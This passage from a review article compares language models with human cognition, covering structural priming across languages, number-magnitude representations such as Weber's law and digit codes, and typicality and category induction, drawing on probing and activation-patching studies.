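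The rarer double-object form increased more in relative terms, and the prepositional form increased more in absolute terms. Pucci and colleagues regard the relative increase as consistent with the inverse frequency effect, but equally strong primes could produce the same pattern. Suppose that, without a prime, 20% of completions are prepositional and 1% are double-object, and that each prime triples the odds of its own form. The prepositional share then rises to 43% and the double-object share to 2.9%, so the rarer form nearly triples while the other only about doubles. The counts are also uncertain because a program sorted the completions. In a hand-checked sample from one EuroLLM model, only half of the completions that the program labelled prepositional were in fact prepositional.

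### Priming across languages

The strictest way to remove repeated words is to put the prime in one language and the target in another. Bilingual people still show priming. For example, a Dutch sentence with the prepositional form makes them more likely to use that form in English.

Michaelov and colleagues tested seven multilingual models on the materials from eight such experiments, covering six languages. The last column of the table gives the number of models with a statistically significant effect. Every significant effect was in the same direction as in people.

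| Languages (prime → target) | Choice of form | People in the original study | Models showing priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch → English | Double-object or prepositional | 32 | 6 of 7 |
| English → Dutch | Double-object or prepositional | 32 | 7 of 7 |
| Dutch → English | "The boy's scarf" or "the scarf of the boy" | 24 | 7 of 7 |
| Spanish → English | Active or passive | 24 | 4 of 7 |
| German → English | Double-object or prepositional | 48 | 1 of 7 |
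| English → German | Double-object or prepositional | 48 | 2 of 7 |
| Greek → English | Active or passive | 25 | 5 of 7 |
| Polish → English | Active or passive | 24 | 4 of 7 |

The weak results for German are not clearly a failure. The effects in people were also small, perhaps because German uses the prepositional form in fewer situations.

The Greek results are an unusually good test of whether repeated words explain priming. Two of the models, both from the PolyLM family, were not trained on Greek. They still showed priming from one Greek sentence to another, probably because every Greek passive in the experiment contained the same word, "από". The five models that had learnt Greek all showed priming from Greek to English, where that repetition could not help, but the PolyLM models did not. Repeated words can therefore produce what looks like structural priming in a model that barely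 knows the language, but they cannot explain the priming across languages.

Priming across languages doesn't prove that a model has one shared representation of, say, the passive. It might have separate Dutch and English representations that it has learnt to associate. Training could create this association because writers tend to use similar structures in neighbouring sentences, and some texts switch between languages. Michaelov and colleagues consider this explanation less plausible across languages than within one. Even if it is correct, each representation would have to cover many sentences with different words.

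The direction of the effect may also differ between models and people. In people, priming is most reliable from their first language into their second. In the models, priming was less consistent into Polish or Greek, on which they had less training, than in the reverse direction. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that priming may depend more on knowledge of the target language in models and more on knowledge of the prime language in people. But Polish and Greek also have freer word order and more complicated word endings than English, which could explain the difference.

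### Copying, meaning or structure?

A causal study offers further evidence against simple copying. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, gave Llama models sequences of sentences with the same verb and structure and recorded the activations at the verb of the last sentence. They averaged these activations over ten sequences and added the result to the model's activations while it processed a new sentence with a different verb and no prime. In Llama 2 13B, from layer 15 of 40 onwards, adding activations from prepositional sentences made the prepositional form more probable for every verb tested, and adding activations from double-object sentences made it less probable.

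The text contained no prime, so the model had no earlier words to copy. The activations might still contain the result of copying from the original sentences, but their effect did not depend on a particular verb or noun.

Chat models may appear to copy structure more than they do. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compares replies from 16 models with the replies people gave at the same points in real conversations. The models' replies shared more grammatical patterns with the preceding turn than people's replies did. But two texts can share patterns simply because the patterns are common or one of the texts is long. To control for this, the researchers paired each model's reply with a turn from an unrelated conversation. They found that models did not reuse structure in response to the preceding turn more than people did.

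Similarity of meaning is harder to rule out. The core set of PRIME-LM removes associated words, but the two forms of a giving sentence still differ in whether the recipient, usually a person, comes before or after the thing given. Likewise, an active sentence mentions the actor first, while a passive first mentions the person or thing acted on. A model that had learnt to predict the same order of person and thing as in the previous sentence could show priming without representing grammatical structure, even across languages. The activations that Zhou and colleagues added might encode this order.

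An order of roles is still more abstract than a list of words, and Sinclair and colleagues deliberately include it in their definition of structure. Researchers could separate it from grammar by using primes such as "The widow left the car at the church", which has the same arrangement of phrases as the prepositional form but no recipient. If such primes favoured "The guest threw the pot to the lady" over the double-object version, the order of giver, gift and recipient could not explain the preference.

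Xiao, Bennie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Cognition*, studied priming with pictures, which convey meaning more directly. They gave models that accept images a priming sentence and then a new picture to describe, and measured priming by comparing diagrams of the sentences' grammatical structure. The models reused the structure of the prime whether they encoded pictures and text separately or together. In the researchers' own models, the correlation between picture similarity and priming strength was 0.70 with joint encoding and 0.07 with separate encoding.

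Xiao and colleagues consider joint encoding closer to human thinking, but their study did not test people. Accurate captions may also share a structure without any priming if the pictures are similar, for example if both show a person handing something to someone else. When there was a prime, the captions from the models with joint encoding matched the pictures slightly less well, so these models may have been copying some of the prime's content.

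### Do models prime for the same reason as people?

Together, the results support the claim that language models represent something about sentence form that is more general than particular words, but they provide much less evidence that models show priming for the same reason people do.

Psychologists have proposed two causes of priming in people, and both may contribute. One is residual activation, in which a structure stays active for a short time after use and is easier to use again. The other is implicit learning, a longer-lasting change in how strongly a person expects the structure. Ordinary use does not change a language model's weights, so a prime has no effect on the model once it is no longer in the text. While the prime is still in the text, however, a model might do something equivalent to learning by adjusting its predictions after each unexpected structure.

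Zhou and colleagues looked for such an adjustment. The activations they extracted contained information about how far the structure of the prime departed from what its verb normally takes, which error-driven learning would need. But when they added these activations to the model, that information did not change its choice of structure. The activations mostly carried over the verb's own preference. Those from verbs that favour the prepositional form pushed the model further towards that form, which is the opposite of what the inverse frequency effect predicts. When the researchers edited the activations to reverse each verb's preference, this relationship also reversed, so the verb's preference did affect the choice. Since the inverse frequency effect appears when a real prime is in the text, it must depend on something that this method doesn't capture.

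The models may also have learnt the whole pattern from human writing. People prime themselves as they write, so their texts repeat structures more often than chance would predict, especially after unusual structures. Learning this regularity would help a model predict text. Jumelet and colleagues point out that the inverse frequency effect is detectable in collections of human text, so models could have learnt it there. They would then be reproducing an effect of human learning without learning in that way themselves.

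Consistent with this explanation, Sinclair and colleagues found no notable priming in two older networks trained on sentences in shuffled order. These networks also differed from the others in design, so the comparison is only suggestive. Training the same model once on ordered text and once on shuffled text would be a direct test. If priming appeared only after training on ordered text, the model would have learnt it from the way sentences follow one another.

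The timing of the lexical boost could provide another test. Hartsuiker and colleagues (2008) found that in people the boost from a repeated verb fades while structural priming persists. An attention head can match a verb to an earlier occurrence many sentences back, so a boost produced by copying need not fade. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, repeating an item helped base models regardless of the gap, which suggests that their lexical boost might last too. Sinclair and colleagues varied the distance only for sentences with different verbs, so their results do not show whether the boost fades in models.

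## Number comparison and the sense of magnitude

Infants and monkeys can compare amounts of food without words, and adults seem to rely on a similar rough sense of amount even when they read numbers. *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality* (Moyer and Landauer, 1967) showed that people take longer to choose the larger of 8 and 9 than the larger of 2 and 9, even though everybody knows the order of the digits. According to *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022), the participants were Stanford University students who picked the larger of two digits between 1 and 9. They were slower and slightly less accurate when the digits were close together.

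Psychologists distinguish three effects in such comparisons:

- The distance effect: people compare 2 and 8 faster than 2 and 3.
- The size effect: at the same distance, people compare small numbers faster than large ones, so they are quicker with 1 and 2 than with 8 and 9.
- The ratio effect: people are faster when the larger number is a greater multiple of the smaller one.

### The mental number line

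The usual explanation is that people turn each digit into a position on a mental number line and then compare the positions, much as they would compare the lengths of two sticks. In Moyer and Landauer's version, as Banks, Fujii and Kayra-Stuart describe it, the position is roughly the logarithm of the number. The distance between two numbers then depends only on their ratio:

distance between *a* and *b* = ln *b* − ln *a* = ln(*b* ÷ *a*)

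On this line, 1 and 2 are 0.69 apart, but 8 and 9, which also differ by one, are only 0.12 apart. The numbers 1 and 9 are 2.20 apart. If people take longer to compare numbers that are closer together on the line, all three effects follow.

It also leads to Weber's law, which says that the smallest difference a person can detect is a fixed proportion of the amount:

ΔS ÷ S = k

Here S is the amount, ΔS is the smallest detectable difference, and k is the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.20 can just tell 10 dots from 12, or 100 from 120. Both pairs are 0.18 apart on the logarithmic line, so they should be equally hard to tell apart if the line is equally blurred everywhere. An evenly spaced line that gets more blurred as numbers grow would produce nearly the same results, so the three effects do not prove that the line is logarithmic. They also do not show which process produces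 them. The 2022 paper presents a small neural network, built only to compare numbers, that shows distance and ratio effects too.

### Replacing reaction time

A language model's running time doesn't indicate how hard a comparison is, so researchers need a substitute for reaction time. In *Human Behavioral Benchmarking*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) used the cosine similarity between numbers' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network. They assumed that numbers with more similar embeddings are harder to tell apart. By this measure, models showed all three effects.

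In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) applied the same measure to activations deeper in the network, using the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences such as "The number after two is three". The distance and ratio effects were almost perfectly regular in both BERT, a 2018 model from Google, and the much newer Qwen2.5-Math. The size effect was stable in BERT, but in Qwen2.5-Math it appeared only in sentences about a greater number or the next number, not in those about a smaller number or the previous one. If the model used a single fixed number line, the effect should appear in all of these sentences.

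In these experiments, the models never had to decide which of two numbers was larger. Writers use neighbouring numbers in similar sentences, so any system that learns from word use is likely to represent them similarly. It might still compare numbers in a way that doesn't rely on that similarity.

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, did ask for comparisons, and measured the model's confidence:

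confidence = P(right answer) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

GPT-3 was too certain when researchers asked it to compare two numbers directly, so they made the task harder by first stating that x is one number and y is another, then asking whether x is less or greater than y. Its confidence generally rose with the distance between the numbers, and also with the difference in size between animals, from ant to whale. There was no such effect for letters of the alphabet, and for months it was reversed, with GPT-3 more confident about neighbouring months than distant ones. Writers often mention neighbouring months together, which may explain the reversal, but they do the same with neighbouring numbers, so familiar pairs cannot explain both results. GPT-3 may have had something like a scale for size without one for order. Newer models usually compare plain numbers so well that researchers have to use harder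 questions to find any effect.

### Numbers as amounts and as strings of digits

A model may read "911" as an amount or as a telephone number, in which case its size is irrelevant. To find out how models treat numbers, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. One is based on logarithms and, apart from a tiny adjustment for zero, it simplifies to a ratio:

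numerical distance = 1 − (smaller ÷ larger)

The other is edit distance, the smallest number of digits one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. For example, 100 and 200 have an edit distance of 1, while 199 and 200 have an edit distance of 3 although they are almost equal.

The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each measure accounted for, averaged over the models. In two of the conditions, the prompt used programming notation to mark the numbers as integers or as strings.

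| How the prompt presented the numbers | Numerical distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a label | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| As integers | 65% | 16% | 72% |
| As strings | 41% | 31% | 62% |

When the researchers replaced the ratio-based measure with the difference between the numbers, the two measures together accounted for 57% instead of 73%. The ratings therefore fit a compressed number line better than an evenly spaced one, but they also reflect shared digits, even when the prompt identifies the numbers as integers.

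Shared digits also led to wrong decisions. The researchers told models that they needed a compound at about 785 parts per million and could choose between test tubes with 685 and 791. The second is much closer to the target, but the first shares two digits with it. On questions like this, Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube 37% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 11% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the figures rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%. The bias was very small in GPT-4o on this task, so it is not an inevitable result of learning numbers from text.

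### Logarithmic geometry without matching behaviour

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison with human magnitude judgements. It is a preprint by one independent researcher, who registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. The main models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Cacioli recorded their activations for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, measured the distance between the activations for every pair of numbers, and tested whether those distances followed the difference between the numbers themselves or between their logarithms.

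The logarithmic pattern fitted best in both models at all 16 layers of the main analysis, which covered the upper half of each network. In Llama, at the layers where the pattern was clearest, it accounted for 83–88% of the variation, compared with 14–32% for plain differences. Durations from a second to a year and lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres also fitted a logarithmic pattern better than a linear one, though a slightly weaker compression sometimes fitted durations best. Cacioli cautions that other smooth forms of compression would give similar results.

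The models' answers were less consistent. Cacioli asked them to compare quantities in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy depended on the ratio between the quantities. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the confidence interval was wide (0.04 to 0.36). Mistral's answers depended more on the absolute difference, and its Weber fraction was 0.53. Qwen 2.5 7B, which Cacioli added later, had a Weber fraction of 0.18, but the interval was too wide (0.04 to 1.53) to show much.

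Llama's match with people is also weaker than its Weber fraction suggests. A person with an equally blurred logarithmic line, who is right 75% of the time when two amounts differ by 20%, should be right about 57% of the time when they differ by 5%, and almost always when one is three times the other. Llama did better than this on the 5% differences, with 75% accuracy, but worse on the threefold differences, with 89%. The comparison is inexact because Cacioli corrected the Weber fraction for a preference for one answer position and these accuracies are uncorrected, but two systems can still have the same Weber fraction and make quite different errors.

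On durations and lengths, both models performed at chance, between 47% and 50%, despite their logarithmic geometry. The questions mixed units, as in "1 year" and "200 days", so the models may have failed at converting them, which weakens the evidence that they did not use the geometry. Cacioli had planned to switch to single units if this problem arose, but did not. Prompt format also affected Mistral's results with plain digits. It scored 50% with one prompt, because it kept choosing the same position, and nearly 100% with another, so the first score did not measure its ability to compare digits.

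### Which layers affect the answer

To test whether the models used their logarithmic geometry, Cacioli fitted a direction in the activations that tracked the logarithm of the number, and pushed the activations along it while the models made comparisons. In Llama, a push at layer 5 changed the probability of the answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as a push in a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random push, though the paper gives the size of this effect as 0.1 points in one place and 1.1 in another. The difference between layers was smaller in Mistral, where the effect was 2.9 times that of a random push at layer 13 and 2.3 times at layer 22.

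This test was exploratory. The planned test used plain digits, which both models compared so accurately that their answers had little room to change. A push at layer 23 may also fail because attention heads have already carried information about the numbers to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer. In that case, the model could have compared the numbers using a rougher representation of magnitude in early layers, without using the clearer pattern in later layers.

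### Why a model might compress numbers

Cacioli's explanation for the geometry is efficient coding, which researchers also use to explain Weber's law in animals. Suppose that a system can keep only a limited number of positions distinct, and that it works best if frequent numbers get more room than rare ones. If the number *s* occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/*s*, it should get a share of the line proportional to 1/*s*. The position of *n* is the sum of the shares up to that point:

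position of *n* = ∫₁ⁿ (1/*s*) d*s* = ln *n*

Small numbers are much more common in text. Cacioli counted about 6 million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in half a million web documents and found that frequency fell roughly in proportion to 1/*s*^0.77. In the simple version above, this would make position proportional to *n*^0.23, which is less compressed than a logarithm. The gap between 1 and 2 would be about four times the gap between 8 and 9, compared with about six times on a logarithmic scale. The exponent that Cacioli fitted to the models' activations was about 0.01, which is practically logarithmic. Cacioli cites theoretical work that predicts roughly logarithmic compression for a range of frequency patterns, including this one, and suggests that the network's limited capacity may add to the compression. The frequencies therefore explain why compression occurs, but don't clearly explain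 why it is so strong.

The evidence is also only correlational, since nobody trained these models on text with different number frequencies. If the explanation is right, it supports a shared-problem reading, because people also see small numbers more often than large ones.

### A separate code for each digit

A different representation appears in two closely related models. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) first asked Llama 3 8B to compare numbers that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. The model was slightly less accurate on the hundreds than on the other digits, although a distance effect should have made them the easiest, because those numbers were at least 100 apart.

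Levy and Geva then fitted probes to the activations and found that the model arranged the values of each digit in a circle, like a clock with ten hours, with separate circles for the units, tens and hundreds. Because 9 is next to 0 on each circle, the circles don't work as a scale of size. The probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. Reading the whole number from a single circle worked less than 1% of the time.

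Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses its circular representations of digits to produce answers. They gave it sums such as "375 + 0 =" and changed its activations to move one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. Moving the activations along a straight line for magnitude worked less than 1% of the time. The circular representations therefore influence the answer, but they acknowledge that the model may also represent numbers in other ways.

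Cacioli's study does not rule out an exact digit code. It found that the logarithm of a number explained the activations much better than its digit count did, but this comparison did not test whether the models represent the individual digits. Apart from 15 and 150, every number in the study was a single digit or a single digit followed by zeros, so the results could show little about how the models combine hundreds, tens and units. The same model may well have both a rough magnitude and an exact digit code.

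People may also represent numbers both digit by digit and as wholes. If they compared the tens first and looked at the units only to break a tie, they would be as quick to compare 71 with 65 as 79 with 65. Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler (1990) found that people got faster as the distance between the numbers grew, and concluded that they mostly compare two-digit numbers as wholes. But *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) cites later evidence from Nuerk and colleagues that people process tens and units separately. For example, 42 and 57 are easier to compare than 47 and 62, although both pairs are 15 apart, because in the second pair the smaller number has the larger unit. Llama therefore resembles people in using a digit code, but its equal difficulty with hundreds and units does not fit the human distance effect. In sums, a wrong digit can put Llama's answer out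 by exactly 10 or 100, which raises a separate question about carrying.

### When two rules imitate a number line

A model can appear to compare magnitudes without relying on them when it is asked to compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) gave such questions to seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy was high when the quantities were very different and dropped sharply when they were nearly equal, as would be expected if the models used a mental number line.

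The researchers then tried to predict which quantity a model would prefer. For metric lengths in one Qwen3 model, the true difference on a logarithmic scale accounted for 69% of the variation in its preferences, while two simple cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, accounted for 82%. Among nearly equal quantities, the true difference accounted for only 2% and the cues for 76%. The true difference did so poorly partly because it hardly varies among such pairs, but the cues still predicted the model's mistakes well.

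The number and unit cues also explain why accuracy drops when two quantities are close. If quantities in different units are nearly equal, the larger number must go with the smaller unit, so the cues conflict. With 110 cm and 1.2 m, the larger number suggests that 110 cm is longer, but the larger unit suggests that 1.2 m is. When the quantities are very different, the cues agree more often, or one is much stronger than the other. A model can therefore make most of its errors on close pairs even if it never converts the quantities to a common scale.

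Sasaki and colleagues also replaced parts of the activations with parts from other questions. Changing the parts aligned with the difference in numbers and the difference in units moved answers in the predicted direction more reliably than changing the parts aligned with each quantity's size on a common scale. Changing the parts aligned with size still worked better than chance, so the models represented overall size to some extent, but the differences in numbers and units explained their answers better.

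### Magnitudes that do not reach the answer

The gap between what a model represents and what it answers is largest when two numbers are in different notations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models were right 50–70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet linear probes on the same models' activations identified the larger number in 94–99% of cases. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models were always right.

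A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information it finds. There is stronger evidence in the fact that models whose early layers gave the best probe results also tended to answer best, even though probes worked much better in later layers. This resembles Cacioli's finding that early layers affected the answer more, but it is a correlation across only seven models. Yuchi and colleagues also trained the models on the task, and found that average accuracy rose further, from 91.6% to 94.8%, when the training rewarded activations that a probe could read. Representing magnitude more clearly may therefore help, although the extra training also gave the models another signal about the right answers.

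GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, was right 94% of the time and, like people, made more of its mistakes when the numbers were close. Its activations are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a number line is responsible. In the smaller models, a human-like geometry does not necessarily produce the answer. A probe could pick the larger number from Mistral 7B's activations 96% of the time, but the model itself almost always chose whichever number came second.

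## Typicality, categories and inherited properties

Robins and penguins are both birds, but people treat the robin as the better example. Psychologists use the term typicality for how good an example something is of its category. In 1975, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had 209 native English speakers rate how well various things represented their categories. They rated robins and canaries as better examples of birds than penguins and emus, and chairs and sofas as better examples of furniture than clocks and vases.

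People are also quicker to confirm that a typical member belongs to its category, and they learn a new category faster from typical members.

### Why typicality counted against definitions

People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is. The older view of a concept as a definition, a list of conditions that every member must meet, doesn't explain this difference, because robins and penguins both meet all the conditions and so are both full members. Rosch's work led to prototype theory, in which people organise a category around its best examples. According to exemplar theory, its main rival, people store individual examples and compare new things with them.

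Typicality doesn't rule out definitions, because people still agree that penguins are birds. They might use a definition to decide membership and rough resemblance to answer quickly. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) found that membership itself can be a matter of degree, which is harder to reconcile with definitions.

### Generalising from robins to birds

People are fairly willing to believe that all birds have sesamoid bones if they learn that robins have them, but less willing if they learn that penguins do. This is category-based induction, in which people extend a new property from one category to another. Researchers use unfamiliar or invented properties so that people don't answer from what they already know about the property.

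Osherson and colleagues (1990) explained many such judgements with the similarity-coverage model:

strength = a × similarity + (1 − a) × coverage

Similarity is how much the category in the conclusion resembles the most similar category in the evidence. Coverage is based on the smallest category that includes everything mentioned. It is the average of how much each member of that category resembles the most similar category in the evidence. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between similarity and coverage. When the conclusion is about the whole category, the strength equals the coverage.

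Suppose that there are only five kinds of bird, with these made-up similarities:

| | Robin | Sparrow | Hawk | Duck | Penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to robin | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Similarity to penguin | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The argument from robins to all birds has a strength of (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2) ÷ 5 = 0.64, and the argument from penguins has a strength of 0.44. With a = 0.5, the argument from robins to sparrows has a strength of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.77, and the one from robins to penguins has a strength of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.42.

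The model therefore rates "robins, so all birds" (0.64) above "robins, so penguins" (0.42). This violates the rules of probability, because penguins must have any property that all birds have. Osherson and colleagues found that people often make this mistake, known as the inclusion fallacy.

The model also predicts that extra evidence can weaken an argument, which psychologists call non-monotonicity. If flies have a property, bees may well have it too. If flies and orangutans have it, the smallest category that includes everything mentioned grows from insects to animals. Most animals resemble neither a fly nor an orangutan, so coverage falls.

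### Where GPT-4 agreed with people and where it did not

Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, tested 11 of these patterns on people and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They made 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles, and asked which argument in each pair was stronger. GPT-3.5 did poorly and often responded to superficial features such as the order of the arguments. GPT-4 agreed with the 110 people that arguments are stronger when the evidence is similar to the conclusion, when it is typical of the category, and when the conclusion is more specific. The agreement broke down elsewhere:

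| Pattern | People showed it for | GPT-4 showed it for |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion fallacy | Vehicles | None, and reversed it for birds |
| Varied evidence better supports a conclusion about the whole category | None, and reversed it for vehicles | Mammals and birds |
| An unrelated addition weakens a conclusion about the whole category | All three | Mammals and birds |
| An unrelated addition weakens a conclusion about one member | Birds and vehicles | None, and reversed it for all three |

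GPT-4 differs from people most clearly in the last row. In its written reasoning, it often treated additional examples as a reason for greater confidence. People may instead assume that whoever supplies the evidence has chosen it helpfully, and a helpful person would not mention orangutans to support a conclusion about bees. GPT-4's reversal is evidence that it does not judge arguments by similarity and coverage as Osherson and colleagues describe. Its agreement with people about similarity and typicality is weaker evidence about how it judges arguments, since almost any sensible way of generalising would favour similar evidence.

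In a second experiment, 610 people rated single arguments. GPT-4's ratings matched theirs nearly as well as the similarity-coverage model did when the conclusion was about a particular animal or vehicle. But for arguments from one mammal to all mammals, its ratings were uncorrelated with people's. A lack of knowledge about the animals is unlikely to be the main problem, because GPT-4's similarity ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.6 in all three domains.

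These results may overstate GPT-4's performance, because Han and colleagues reported results for the prompt that worked best, out of four in the first experiment and five in the second. GPT-4's training data also probably included the 1990 paper that introduced the patterns. Much more capable models have since replaced GPT-4, and they may not share its mistakes about additional evidence.

### Typicality in probabilities

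In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) used Rosch's ratings to test two kinds of model more directly. Causal models, such as GPT-2, predict each word from the words before it. Masked models, such as BERT, fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides.

The researchers first measured how probable a category word was after the name of a member, such as "bird" after "A robin is a", for 565 things in ten categories. The word was more probable after more typical members, but the correlations with people's ratings were modest, between 0.24 and 0.41. They then tested induction by measuring how probable a sentence such as "All birds can dax" was after "Robins can dax", and found correlations between 0.27 and 0.45. Larger models generally matched people better in the first test, but size made almost no difference in the second.

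A model might raise the probability of "All birds can dax" simply because "can dax" has just appeared. Misra and colleagues therefore measured how much the first sentence raised the probability of the same claim about an unrelated category, such as fruits. They also shuffled the words of the first sentence. Together, the two effects accounted for 43% of the variation in the original scores. The researchers removed both effects before calculating the correlations above.

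In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023) repeated the first test on 50 variants of each model, which they made by switching off a random selection of its units, typically one in ten. They also analysed each category separately, because "bird" and "sport" may differ in probability for reasons unrelated to typicality. The probabilities still followed typicality in nearly every category.

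Roberts and colleagues also used the variants to measure uncertainty, dividing the spread of their probabilities by the average. In masked models, uncertainty was higher for atypical members, which the researchers compare to people's greater certainty about typical ones. In causal models, it was higher for typical members, so these models look human-like in their probabilities but not in their uncertainty. The researchers suggest that people seldom write anything as obvious as "A sparrow is a bird", which leaves a causal model little to learn from. They couldn't check this because GPT-2's training text is not public. However, 50 damaged copies of one network are not much like 50 people, and the researchers do not claim that they are.

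### Categories without their inner structure

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked for typicality inside more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They took 1,049 words from three classic studies, including Rosch's, and clustered them by the similarity of their embeddings or activations. They then compared the clusters with the human categories, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. At the best layer, the models scored about 0.55 on average.

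Typicality was much harder to find. If a model represented robins as more typical birds than penguins, one might expect its embedding for "bird" to be closer to "robin" than to "penguin". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. BERT reached 0.38, and the much older word vectors Word2Vec and GloVe also did better than most modern causal models.

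This doesn't establish that the models lack typicality. The test assumes that a model stores typicality as closeness to the category's name, but a causal model might compute it from several features when the context makes it relevant. GPT-2 and similar models did show modest typicality effects in their predictions. Applying both measures to the same current models would show whether typicality is missing or represented differently.

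Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress information more efficiently than people do but preserve less meaning. Their evidence is that the program's groups scored better than human categories on a measure that penalises spread within each group. But the program forms its groups by reducing that spread in the same embeddings, so human categories would probably score worse even if people and models organised the world for the same purposes.

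### Are corgis daxable?

Property inheritance runs from a category to its members, the opposite direction from induction. If dogs have a made-up property, such as being "daxable", corgis should have it too. Someone who stored categories as a tree, with corgis under dogs and dogs under animals, would apply the property equally to every breed.

Sloman (1998) found that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds. Sloman concluded that people may judge similarity instead of consulting a stored tree of categories. Like belief bias, this is a content effect, because the form of the inference is the same in both cases.

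Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked whether similarity has the same influence on models. They tested four instruction-tuned models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters on 4,032 pairs of categories. In half the pairs, the second category belonged to the first. The other half included some pairs chosen to be similar and others with nothing in common. The table shows four answers Gemma 2 9B gave when told that garden tools are daxable. The similarities come from people's choices of the odd one out among three objects.

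| Are these daxable? | Counted as a garden tool | Similarity to garden tools | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovels | Yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Hoses | Yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Spears | No | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Ham | No | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The models answered 79–90% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and on how the researchers measured similarity. Similarity helped explain many of the errors. False positives tended to involve non-members that resemble members of the category, such as spears, while false negatives tended to involve less similar members. But membership mattered more than similarity. On average, the models favoured "yes" for most groups of members, even dissimilar ones, but rarely for non-members.

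The models mostly answered "no" when the question mentioned a different invented property from the premise, so they were not just repeating the property. They were less sensitive to the direction of the inference. When the researchers swapped the categories, asking whether garden tools are daxable if shovels are, "yes" changed to "no" in only 24–49% of cases. A "yes" can be a reasonable guess in this direction, but the premise no longer guarantees it.

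The comparison with people has two gaps. Sloman didn't test categories outside the larger one, so we don't know whether people would also be tempted to say that spears are daxable. The prompt also didn't specify that *all* garden tools are daxable. In ordinary English, "birds fly" is true even though penguins don't, so some hesitation about an unusual member may be reasonable.

### Can membership be separated from similarity?

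Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that computes whether one category belongs to another. They used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that is trained to find the directions in the activations that carry this information. They ran the model on "birds" and "robins", copied the activations along those directions into a run on "birds" and "orchids", and checked whether the answer changed from "no" to "yes". As a control, they trained the same method to produce two irrelevant words instead of "yes" and "no", and it worked less well.

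With the similarity measure based on people's choices, the best interventions had the intended effect in 80–85% of cases. On a harder set of low-similarity members and high-similarity non-members, success fell to 63–67%. Directions that carried only membership should have worked equally well on both sets. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are entangled inside the models.

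The drop was much smaller, from 86–90% to 81–85%, with a similarity measure derived from text. The drop may also partly repeat the behavioural result. On the ordinary mix of pairs, the interventions succeeded about as often as the models answered correctly. The models probably made more mistakes on the harder pairs, and copying the activations behind a wrong answer can't be expected to produce a right one. Limiting the test to pairs that the model had answered correctly would show whether the directions themselves mix membership with similarity. Even if they do, another set of directions might carry membership alone.

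### Frequency and copying

Imitation might also explain all these results. Writers may mention typical birds more often, or more often call them birds, and a model could learn these habits without organising categories as people do. Several controls rule out parts of this explanation.

A word's own frequency is the easiest explanation of typicality effects to rule out. Misra and colleagues always measured the probability of the category word or of a sentence about the category, so assigning "robin" a higher probability than "emu" did not raise a model's score. Roberts and colleagues also counted how often each item occurs in BERT's training text, and found no correlation with typicality. However, the typicality effect was stronger in categories whose members were mentioned often. The correlation between average frequency and the size of the effect was 0.7 across the ten categories, and 0.98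 without tools and toys. BERT seems to need many examples of a category before its predictions reflect typicality.

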